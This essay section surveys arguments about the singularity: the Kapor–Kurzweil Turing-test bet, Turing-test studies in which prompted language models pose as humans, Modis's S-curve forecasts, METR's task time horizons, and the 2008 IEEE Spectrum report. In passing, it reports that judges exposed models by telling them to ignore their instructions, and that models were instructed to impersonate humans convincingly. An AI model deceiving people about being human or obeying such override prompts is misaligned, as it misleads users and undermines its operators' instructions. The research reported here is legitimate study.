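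Kapor set out his case in *Why I Think I Will Win*. A judge in a Turing test may ask about anything, including art, personal history and relationships. Kapor argued that people learn about such things through their bodies, senses and emotions, which computers lack. Kurzweil expected machines to learn by reading, but Kapor argued that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words, so it is not in books. He thought a machine that had read a whole library would resemble an idiot savant, and a smart judge would expose it by asking what it is like to be human. He could imagine a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as IBM's Watson did in 2011, because he thought that took only stored facts.

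He also doubted that the brain only processes information. Scientists had abandoned their earlier comparison of the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected them to abandon the comparison to a computer too.

Kurzweil's case rested on his timetable for hardware and for reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that scientists had already reverse-engineered two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected that a machine that had mastered basic language could then read all of human literature and millions of websites. In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), he called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have bodies, and would learn from dealing with people and from watching them interact online. He also thought the Turing test was harder for a machine than for a person, since the machine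 had to invent a life story and defend it. He claimed that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could pass a properly designed test.

Kapor was blunter in 2007, when he told *Fortune* that the singularity was "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people" and that a religious impulse drove it. Intelligent design is the doctrine, popular with American creationists, that living things must have had a designer. The insult is far better known than his 2002 essay, but the essay is more useful criticism because it committed him to a claim that experiments can check.

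### The rules

Alan Turing left many details of his test open, and Kurzweil published the rules for the bet in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee of three, with one member from each side and a third whom those two choose, appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours, a total of eight hours per judge. All four candidates may invent a life story. The judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

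- at least two of the three judges take it for a human;
- its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils.

Without the second condition, the computer could pass because two generous judges had called every candidate human. But the ranking makes a single trial a noisy measure. If the judges could not tell the computer from the foils and ranked the candidates at random, the computer would have a nine in sixteen chance of meeting the second condition. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. On those odds, it would meet the ranking condition at least once in three trials about 92 per cent of the time, and in all three about 18 per cent of the time. The committee would have to choose one of these standards or something in between.

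### Turing tests since 2025

In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long period of dubious claims, and the contest did not follow the rules of his bet with Kapor. Language models provide much better evidence that a machine can pass the test.

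Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, listed the bet's rules among several versions of the test in their first report, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), but ran the standard version. Each judge spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. A judge who could not tell them apart would pick the machine half the time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was told to act as an introverted young person who used slang. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so they were not merely guessing.

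In a second experiment, with fifteen-minute conversations, GPT-5 won 59 per cent and Llama 56 per cent. Llama had won 65 per cent of the five-minute games among paid online participants. Llama's fall could be chance, but anyone who trusts long interviews would expect a fall.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish. They predicted that the model would fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday speech differs greatly from the formal language. Thirty-six judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 with no time limit. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few judges, the true rate at which Finns would be right could still be nearly two in three.

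| | The bet | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes with both at once | No limit, but about five questions per judge |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and paid online participants | Volunteers from a university's list |
| Human rivals | Three | One | One |
| To pass | Fool two judges and match two foils in the ranking | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance |

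These results weaken Kapor's argument. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the models had learned from a great deal of writing about love or the feel of the wind. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the model to ignore its instructions. In the Finnish test, judges were wrong as often as right when they asked about the body and physical surroundings, but did slightly better than chance when they relied on memories, feelings and tastes. Kapor was right that people do not learn such things from books, but wrong to conclude that a machine could not learn from books to talk about them convincingly.

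One result does favour him. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A two-hour interview with a judge who has lived through an experience the machine has to fake would be much harder than any of these tests. Jones and Bergen leave expert judges and interviews of an hour or more to future work.

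The bet is still open. The Long Now Foundation explains in *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) that it adjudicates a bet when the end date passes, but the rules let Kurzweil win earlier if a computer passes a session. His chances look far better than they did in 2002, because models already fool ordinary judges in short conversations and have three more years to improve.

A win would not prove everything Kurzweil said it would. Without instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games, and Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Lanier had predicted in 2000 that a program would certainly win the annual Turing test prize in the coming years, and had warned that a machine can pass because people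 have lowered their standards. His example was Americans who borrowed money they did not need to please credit-rating software.

### The software objection today

Lanier's objection needs a different test, since a program might imitate a person in conversation without being able to write software. Language models can do both, and programmers now routinely use them to produce working code from descriptions in ordinary English. Engineers did this by writing training programs that adjusted billions of numbers until a model predicted text well, rather than by coding these abilities line by line. With more computing power, the models became better at translation, conversation and programming. This is the link between quantity and quality that Lanier listed as the fifth belief, and for this kind of software he was wrong to reject it. The models are also less brittle, and can usually answer a misspelt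 request, though the answer may be wrong.

Lanier's complaints about ordinary software have held up better. Code from a language model still has to work alongside decades of older code, and somebody has to find the mistakes in it. Lanier thought that many of the bad habits that spoil software "might arise even if non-human agents were writing the code". But he also expected messy software to prevent machines from becoming more capable, and it did not. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, revived the software objection in 2011, basing it on the difficulty of understanding the mind.

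Lanier still dislikes the singularity. In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an extract from his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*, he calls it "an apocalyptic idea" and likens extreme technophiles to religious fundamentalists. In *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, he argues that people should think of language models as tools, and as a new way of combining the work of everyone whose writing went into them. Unlike his argument from 2000, this one does not depend on software staying bad.

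## Theodore Modis and the argument that growth follows S-curves

Lanier and Kapor did not dispute Kurzweil's hardware curve but doubted that it would lead to thinking machines. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecasting consultant, challenged the extrapolation itself. In 2002 he published a set of dates showing that major changes had followed one another faster and faster since the Big Bang, and Kurzweil used them for several charts early in *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis thought the same dates traced the lower half of an S-curve, and that change was already about as fast as it would ever be.

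### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

The formula for a logistic curve, in the form Modis uses, is

f(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint, where the curve has reached half the ceiling, and α sets the speed. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve almost coincides with an exponential, E(t) = M × e^(α(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by this matching exponential gives

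f(t) / E(t) = 1 − f(t) / M

The logistic curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. The following figures assume a ceiling of 1,000 and an early doubling time of ten years.

| Share of ceiling reached | Logistic | Matching exponential | Shortfall | Years from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10.1 | 1% | 66 before |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6 | 5% | 42 before |
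| 10% | 100 | 111 | 10% | 32 before |
| 20% | 200 | 250 | 20% | 20 before |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 900 | 9,000 | 90% | 32 after |

Forty-two years before the midpoint, the S-curve stands at 50 and the matching exponential at 52.6, and few measures of technology are accurate enough to tell them apart. The task is even harder in practice because nobody knows the matching exponential in advance. People fit an exponential to the data they have, and the fit settles on a slightly slower growth rate, which hides part of the gap. A quantity that stands at 50 could have a ceiling of 1,000 or of 100,000, and the early data would look much the same.

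In a 2012 book chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis used this arithmetic against Kurzweil. Once an S-curve has visibly departed from its exponential, by about ten per cent, it has only about a factor of ten left to grow. This is a strong argument when the departure is visible. Otherwise the arithmetic puts no limit on future growth, and a critic has to base any ceiling on something else, such as the size of atoms or the supply of money.

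The formula also implies that a logistic curve's proportional growth rate, α × (1 − f/M), starts at α and can only fall. This matters for the AI data below.

### Twenty-eight milestones

Modis wanted to measure change over the whole history of the universe. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, restates the method of his 2002 study and its results:

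1. He collected lists of the most important events in history from thirteen sources, including one by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and grouped events that fell close together. This left 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a cluster containing the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.
2. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone.
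3. He assumed that all 28 were equally important. The complexity a milestone added is then simply one divided by the wait for the next. The Industrial Revolution came about 123 years before the cluster of modern physics, radio and the aeroplane, so it scores 1/123, or 0.008. The cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy came 45 years before the Internet, so it scores 0.022.
4. He fitted a logistic curve and an exponential to the 27 scores. The 28th milestone had no score yet, because nobody knew when the 29th would come. The horizontal axis was the milestone's number in the list, not its date, because the dates bunch too tightly near the present for either curve to follow them.
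5. He extended both curves and turned the predicted scores back into waiting times.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

By the early 2020s, Modis saw no event since 1995 as important as the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Exponential growth would have produced five by then, so he judged that the S-curve fit better.

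The exponential Modis rejected runs per milestone rather than per year, with each wait about 2.1 times shorter than the one before. Waits that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2021. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil never forecast a singularity for 2021. Under his law of accelerating returns, the rate of progress doubles every decade. Starting from a rate of one milestone every 45 years, the law would put the next two in about 2015 and 2024. That forecast did much better than the one Modis tested.

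The evidence for Modis's S-curve over his exponential depends mostly on the choice of one milestone. He wrote that the two curves fitted the data about equally well except at the last point, where the exponential was too high. The exponential predicted that the next milestone would come about 29 years after the 1950 cluster, but it came after 45. If his sources had counted the personal computer as a separate milestone and dated it to about 1979, the last point would have fitted the exponential almost perfectly, although that exponential would then have reached infinity even sooner, in about 2005.

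Modis answered the complaint that the Big Bang and the invention of agriculture don't belong on the same list. He found that dropping the early milestones hardly changes the fit, because the scores stay tiny and purely exponential until after the fall of Rome. This answers the complaint well, but it also means that only about five of the 28 milestones bear on whether growth is slowing.

### Modis counts AI

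In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis changed his mind about whether a milestone had arrived, counting the emergence of AI in 2023 as an event comparable to the Internet and the printing press. His exponential had put the milestone in 2009 and his logistic in 2033, so neither curve predicted the date well.

Modis repeated the analysis on human history alone, starting with the domestication of fire. He wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences and pooled 128 candidate events, mostly from four lists. One was Carl Sagan's, one was Boyer's, one Modis had drawn up with a colleague, and one ChatGPT produced and Modis checked and edited. The candidates fell into fourteen clusters. The new logistic fit puts the next milestone at 2050 to 2052, and later ones at about 2090 and 2160. The old fit had predicted milestones in 2033 and 2078. The first arrived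 early, which moved the forecast for the second by more than a quarter of a century.

Modis's data contain no slowdown. By his dates, the successive gaps between the latest milestones were 123, 50, 45 and 28 years. The decline appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve. The midpoint of the S-curve, where the rate of change peaks, fell on the last milestone in the 2002 study and falls just before the last milestone in the 2025 study, so the peak has moved forward with the present. That could be a coincidence, but there is little reason to believe the peak has passed until at least one gap gets longer.

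The assumption that milestones are equally important is an even more serious problem. Modis needs it to infer complexity from the waiting times between them. But the singularity dispute is about whether one invention, smarter-than-human intelligence, would matter far more than the Internet or the steam engine. His method must treat such an invention like any other. If machines took over all scientific research in 2040, this would appear in his table as milestone 15, ten years early.

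The choice of events is also subjective, and Modis has been more candid about this than most people who draw such charts. Over the editor's objections, he included a passage in his 2012 chapter suggesting that the acceleration might be an illusion. People remember recent events better, he wrote, and fading memory alone would be enough to produce the exponential pattern. A woman had told him that he should have included Facebook, and he wondered whether anyone would know what it was in a thousand years. In his 2025 paper, he answers that events of the very highest importance probably survive in memory, and that the forecasts depend mainly on the few centuries since the Renaissance, too short a time for much to be forgotten. This is a reasonable answer about forgetting, but it doesn't address the opposite error of promoting a recent event too early, to which the 2023 milestone is the most exposed.

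Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect complexity to decline. Cream and coffee are easy to describe when they are in separate layers or fully mixed, but the swirls in between are not. The physicist Sean Carroll and two colleagues simulated this mixing and found that complexity rose and then fell while entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, kept rising. Modis proposes defining complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, so that an S-shaped rise in entropy produces a bell-shaped curve of complexity. But the argument concerns closed systems, and he acknowledges that the world of his milestones is an open one. The Earth, for example, receives energy from the Sun. He points out that the Sun is about halfway through its life, but that leaves five billion years, so although the physics gives a reason to expect complexity to fall some day, it doesn't give a reason to expect this to happen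 this century.

Modis's most concrete suggestion about causes is demographic. The growth rate of world population peaked about 25 years before his complexity curve does, which is roughly the time a newborn needs to start contributing ideas. He says this isn't proof. If the link is real, it would weaken once machines also began to contribute ideas.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves. He replied, as he had about Moore's law, that new S-curves succeed old ones, so the total keeps rising exponentially. In his 2006 review of Kurzweil's book, Modis answered that an S-curve is slow at both ends, so growth slows at each transition, when the old technology is exhausted and the new one is still small. He also argued that a chain of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve.

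A hypothetical example shows what is true in both positions. Suppose each technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before, and their midpoints are ten years apart. The total then grows tenfold every decade. How smoothly it grows depends on how long each technology takes to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling.

| Time each technology takes to climb | Growth in the five years after a midpoint | Growth in the next five years |
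|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 4 years | 1.9 times | 5.3 times |

When technologies develop slowly, each S-curve overlaps with the next, so the transitions between them are almost invisible. Fast technologies have an obvious lull between curves, during which an observer might well declare that progress has ended. Computing looks like the slow case, since growth on Kurzweil's graph kept accelerating through the changes of technology.

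Modis is right that growth can pause, but a pause does not show that growth has reached its limit. Growth continues through successive S-curves only if people keep inventing new technologies. Kurzweil's evidence that they will is that they have done so in computing for a century. But the curve does not show the physical causes behind those technologies, and a series of S-curves that will end looks the same as an endless one until the last curve flattens.

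Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes–Garreau law, made a different objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kurzweil had written about the "knee" of the curve, where slow growth seems to turn explosive. Kelly pointed out that an exponential has no knee. If a quantity doubles every ten years, half of all its growth to date happened in the last decade and about 94 per cent in the last forty years, so a chart of the past century looks nearly flat until it rises steeply at the right-hand edge. A chart ending a hundred years earlier would look identical once the vertical axis was rescaled. People at every point on the curve would therefore see a flat past and a steep rise ahead.

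This refutes any argument that the present is special because the chart looks steep here, but it doesn't affect two kinds of forecast. A hyperbola has a special date that does not depend on where the chart stops. An exponential can cross a threshold that matters for reasons unrelated to the curve's shape. Kurzweil's 2045 is a date of this second kind, so it doesn't depend on how steep the curve looks, though it may have other faults.

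### Huebner's coming dark age

Jonathan Huebner, the US Navy physicist whom *The New York Times* cited against Kurzweil in 2010, thought the decline had begun long ago. In a 2005 study, he took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population at the time. Innovations per person peaked in 1873, and American patents per person in 1916. Huebner fitted a bell-shaped curve, the same shape Modis used, to the innovation data. Extending the curve, he calculated that the rate would return to its Dark Ages level by 2024.

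The critics objected to the data. Kurzweil called the list of events arbitrary. John Smart, an American futurist who expects a singularity, argued that a growing share of innovation happens inside machines and systems, where historians compiling lists of notable events don't see it. Compilers of any such list also face the reverse of the problem Modis raised about Facebook. Historians writing around 2004 had had little time to judge which inventions of the 1990s were important, and that alone could lower the end of the curve.

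The division by population is a larger problem. Huebner put the current rate at about seven important innovations a year for every billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. But the world had more than ten times as many people in 2005, so on his own figures it was producing more than ten times as many innovations a year, and Kurzweil's law concerns the total. A falling rate per person matters for a different question, whether each new idea takes more people to find, which economists later studied with better data.

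Huebner deserves credit for giving a date by which invention would fall to medieval levels. That date has passed, and only a very odd count would find so little invention in the years that produced mRNA vaccines and language models that write software. His curve failed in the same way as the exponential that Modis rejected. Both were smooth curves fitted to a list of events and extended well past the end of the data.

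### The same dispute over AI

Much better data for the argument came in 2025, when METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, reported that the systems' time horizons were growing exponentially. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. METR gives AI systems a large set of software, machine learning and security tasks, times skilled people on most of them, and estimates how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

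This measure improves greatly on milestones. The tasks are the same for every system, nobody has to decide whether something like Facebook counts as a milestone, and new data arrive every few months. METR considered fitting an S-curve but decided against it, because small changes in the early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania posted *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to METR's figures for fifteen leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth is fastest, was 6 June 2025, so if the fit was right, growth had already begun to slow.

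They did not put a number on the ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's estimates for the leading models on either side of that June, which were one hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and one hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. These imply a ceiling of between three and four hours.

Ge and colleagues also offered a second, theory-based model, which treats AI ability as a product of two technologies, each following its own S-curve. The first is the basic language model. The second is training that teaches a model to reason through a problem before it answers, introduced commercially with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. They put the midpoint for basic models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The combined forecast agrees with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another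 breakthrough of the same size.

They also proved that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially until the first midpoint, rises more and more slowly from each midpoint to the next, and levels off after the last. This is close to Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, except that it ends. They disagree with him only about whether another S-curve will follow, and they said that the data cannot settle that.

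Ge and colleagues' simple sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this is weaker evidence for the sigmoid than it looks because the two curves were fitted by different standards. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by half counts equally for a two-minute model and a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, so the few recent models with long horizons dominate the result. They also computed every error on the same fifteen points they used to fit the curves. They acknowledged both problems, called their model a plausible alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal, and asked others to check it against new data.

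Some of the new data was available before the paper appeared. Seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, METR had added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of about five hours, which was above the sigmoid's ceiling.

### Whether the plateau came

The ceiling of three to four hours did not hold. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, a little above the old trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours by February, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95 per cent interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end was above the ceiling.

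That interval also shows how little one measurement can reveal about a larger ceiling. At the midpoint of an S-curve, a quantity is half what the matching exponential would give. Twelve hours and 24 hours both lie well inside Cotra's range, so nobody could have told from that one result whether AI was still on an exponential or already halfway to a limit.

The test was also becoming too easy. METR (2026) warned in January that its suite had few tasks left that the newest models could not do, and from May it marked all measurements above sixteen hours as unreliable. Anyone who kept plotting scores on the old tasks could have found a plateau in the autumn caused by the limits of the tasks, as happens when a school test is too easy for the best pupils.

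Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR replaced the suite in November with one that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) gives the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

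| | Horizon of the leading models |
|---|---|
| Ceiling implied by the sigmoid | 3 to 4 hours |
| Old trend, extended to the end of 2026 | a little under 20 hours |
| Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 | 24 hours |
| METR's result, November 2026 | about a working week |

The sigmoid was too low by a factor of about ten. The two-part model did no better, because growth continued well past July. The exponential that Ge and colleagues were disputing was also too low. The doubling time had fallen from seven months to less than four, so the proportional growth rate had nearly doubled. On a single logistic curve that rate can only fall, so no choice of ceiling will make one S-curve fit both periods, though two or more in succession still could.

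This result depends on the vertical axis, the part of the time-horizon chart that has drawn the most serious criticism. In October, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR had assumed that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found that this assumption holds fairly well for most lengths, but that tasks taking a person between about two and thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps and take up the same space on METR's chart.

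Their correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fall in the flat region. The estimates for the strongest models barely change, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. They also built a measure of ability that does not use human time as its unit, and after rescaling it followed METR's horizons almost exactly. They are more cautious about longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty for an AI keeps rising at the same rate between 30-hour and 300-hour tasks. If the relationship between length and difficulty flattens again, horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability, and if it steepens, a real improvement could look like a plateau.

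Whether a growth curve bends depends on the units someone chose. This is a much worse problem for Modis's complexity than for METR's time horizons, where outsiders can at least vary the choices and see what happens. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for people who failed the tasks and for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than ten per cent in every version of the analysis. A constant error raises or lowers the whole line without bending it, so METR's finding that growth has not slowed is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler notes that the analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the doubling time.

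The strongest remaining criticism concerns the tasks being measured rather than the shape of the curve. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and training by trial and error works best on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

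Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own offices. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. This is good evidence that a one-week horizon on METR's tasks does not translate to a one-week horizon on ordinary office work, but poor evidence of a ceiling, since the internal horizon was still growing and a few months of data can't distinguish a slow exponential from the start of an S-curve.

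Ge and colleagues had said that continued growth would need another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and nobody has clearly identified one. Part of the acceleration may come from AI systems doing AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its study of Anthropic that November, attributed most of the recent speed-up there to this cause. Neither Modis's curve nor the two-part model has a term for a technology that helps to build its own successor, the mechanism Good described in 1965.

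## The IEEE Spectrum special report of June 2008

In June 2008 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, which brought the argument to working engineers. The magazine's publisher, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional body for people who design chips, computers and robots, so many of its readers built the hardware the forecasts depended on. Writers still cite the report for its list of eminent people who rejected the singularity, but its contributors disagreed with one another more than those citations suggest.

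Glenn Zorpette, an IEEE Spectrum editor, introduced the report in *Waiting for the Rapture*, a title that borrowed the joke from the 1990s. He disputed Kurzweil's claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely, asking why a mere journalist should question it and answering, "Because we all know it's wrong." He criticized the forecasters for careless extrapolation, a poor grasp of neuroscience and physiology, and dates conveniently early enough to give them hope of living for ever.

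Zorpette called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and thought that machines would eventually reproduce everything it does, including consciousness. He disagreed with the singularitarians mostly about when this would happen. He wrote that a conscious computer in 400 years would be of no use to somebody afraid of dying, so believers needed one within about 25.

He said that the editors had invited half a dozen people and that only a few were on record as accepting or rejecting the singularity. That understated the number who were. Vinge had started the modern movement. The economist Robin Hanson had been writing about growth after machine intelligence for a decade, and the nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann had already published criticism of futuristic claims about nanotechnology. Even so, the panelists did disagree.

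### Horgan and the neural code

John Horgan, who would call the movement a cult two years later, wrote *The Consciousness Conundrum*, part of which the blog Integral Options (2008) reprinted. He began with the calculation behind the claim that computers would soon match the brain. A brain has about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If each handles ten electrical pulses a second, the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which was also Kurzweil's figure. Horgan agreed that supercomputers would pass this rate within a decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

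He objected to the assumption that only the pulses matter. Synapses form and dissolve constantly, and hormones and other chemicals change how the cells behave. Nobody knows the neural code, the rules that turn this activity into a perception, a memory or a decision. If the brain also stores information in the exact timing of pulses, or in the chemistry around them, the estimate could be far too low, by an unknown amount. Vinge had noted the same uncertainty in 1993.

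Horgan consulted two Nobel laureates, Gerald Edelman and Eric Kandel. Edelman told him that each brain is unique and never responds to the same stimulus with the same signals twice. Asked how a brain makes a conscious mind, Kandel said, "No one has the foggiest notion." Horgan inferred that each person's mind might follow its own rules, which would make copying it into a computer extremely hard. According to IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, he concluded that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision".

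This is a strong argument against uploading, and no one has since come close to reading a person's memories out of a brain. But it is a weak argument against intelligent machines, which need not copy anybody. The summary of Horgan's updated version, Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, limits the claim to "bionic convergence and psychic uploading". Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who also contributed to the report, did not share Horgan's pessimism about the code. When Horgan later asked him whether scientists would ever crack it, Koch answered "Of course", according to Horgan's *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity and the Quest to Crack Consciousness*.

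Horgan offered one piece of evidence about machines. Marvin Minsky admitted to him that nobody had built an intelligent one. Horgan added that computers could not even tell cats from dogs unless someone painstakingly programmed them to. In 2013, a neural network that had learned the difference from labelled examples won a public contest by sorting about 99 per cent of cat and dog photographs correctly.

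### A picture test for consciousness

Koch and Giulio Tononi, neuroscientists who study consciousness, thought that a conscious machine was possible and would come eventually. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, Koch and Tononi (2008) first identified what they considered unnecessary for consciousness. Dreamers are conscious while cut off from the world. A patient known as H.M. was plainly conscious, although he could form no lasting memories after brain surgery. People remain conscious when they lose the ability to use language, or when they become absorbed in a fast video game and stop reflecting on themselves. Koch and Tononi argued that if evolved creatures can be conscious without these things, a machine can too.

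Koch and Tononi then compared a person watching a screen with a photodiode, a simple light sensor. Both can register whether the screen is on. The sensor has two states, so its response rules out only one alternative. A person who sees darkness also rules out a red screen, the Statue of Liberty and everything else they might have seen, which is far more information. A digital camera with a million such sensors has an enormous number of states, but each sensor works independently, so cutting the chip into pieces would change nothing. A brain that lost its internal connections would lose consciousness. Koch and Tononi concluded that consciousness depends on integrated information, which a system generates only as a whole, and called its measure Φ (phi).

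Koch and Tononi proposed a test for human-level consciousness in which a machine must briefly describe a picture. Their example was a frame from the film *Repo Man*, in which one man points a gun at another in front of shelves of bottles. The machine should recognise a robbery in a liquor shop, say where things are, and explain that one man has his hands up because the other is aiming at him. To pass, it would have to describe every scene so well that a judge could not tell its answers from a person's. No program came close in 2008. Koch and Tononi thought that labelling software would arrive very soon but would miss the danger in the scene, or raise the alarm over a five-year-old with a toy pistol.

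Language models that accept images can now do most of this. They can usually explain what is happening in an unfamiliar film still and why, and they can use context to recognise a toy. They have been less reliable at counting objects and describing where things are. The full standard is harder to meet, since no number of successes can cover every possible scene, but the gap that Koch and Tononi described has largely closed.

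Today's models should be candidates for consciousness by Tononi and Koch's 2008 reasoning, which the two had abandoned long before the models existed. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) held that computers which behaved exactly as people do would experience "next to nothing", even if they ran faithful simulations of the human brain. In their theory, Φ depends on the physical connections in the hardware, and ordinary chips have the wrong kind whatever software they run. In a later talk, summarised in CBMM's *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Koch gave two further reasons for separating intelligent behaviour, including speech, from experience.

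The change was principled, since no machine had yet passed their test. It also exposed a flaw in their original proposal. They had ruled out the camera because of how its parts connect, but then proposed to judge machines by their answers alone. Anyone who accepts the theory has to look inside the machine, which makes the test unnecessary. Without the theory, there is little reason to think that describing pictures shows consciousness.

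### Brooks and the four children

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, agreed that machines would one day think. In *I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot*, he argued that people are themselves machines, so nothing prevents other machines from being as capable. But he rejected the idea of a single breakthrough. At the Singularity Summit the year before, he had called the singularity "a period, not an event", according to IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*. He expected that customer demand would lead engineers to build better systems in fits and starts, and he strongly suspected that true artificial intelligence would not arrive before 2030.

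Brooks named four abilities that any such system would need, and tied each to the age at which children have it.

| Ability | Brooks's example | Machines in 2008 | Machines by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition of a two-year-old | Recognising an unfamiliar kind of shoe as a shoe | Made mistakes no child makes | Routine from photographs |
| Language of a four-year-old | Following accents, idioms and unfinished sentences | Mostly hard or impossible | Routine in many languages |
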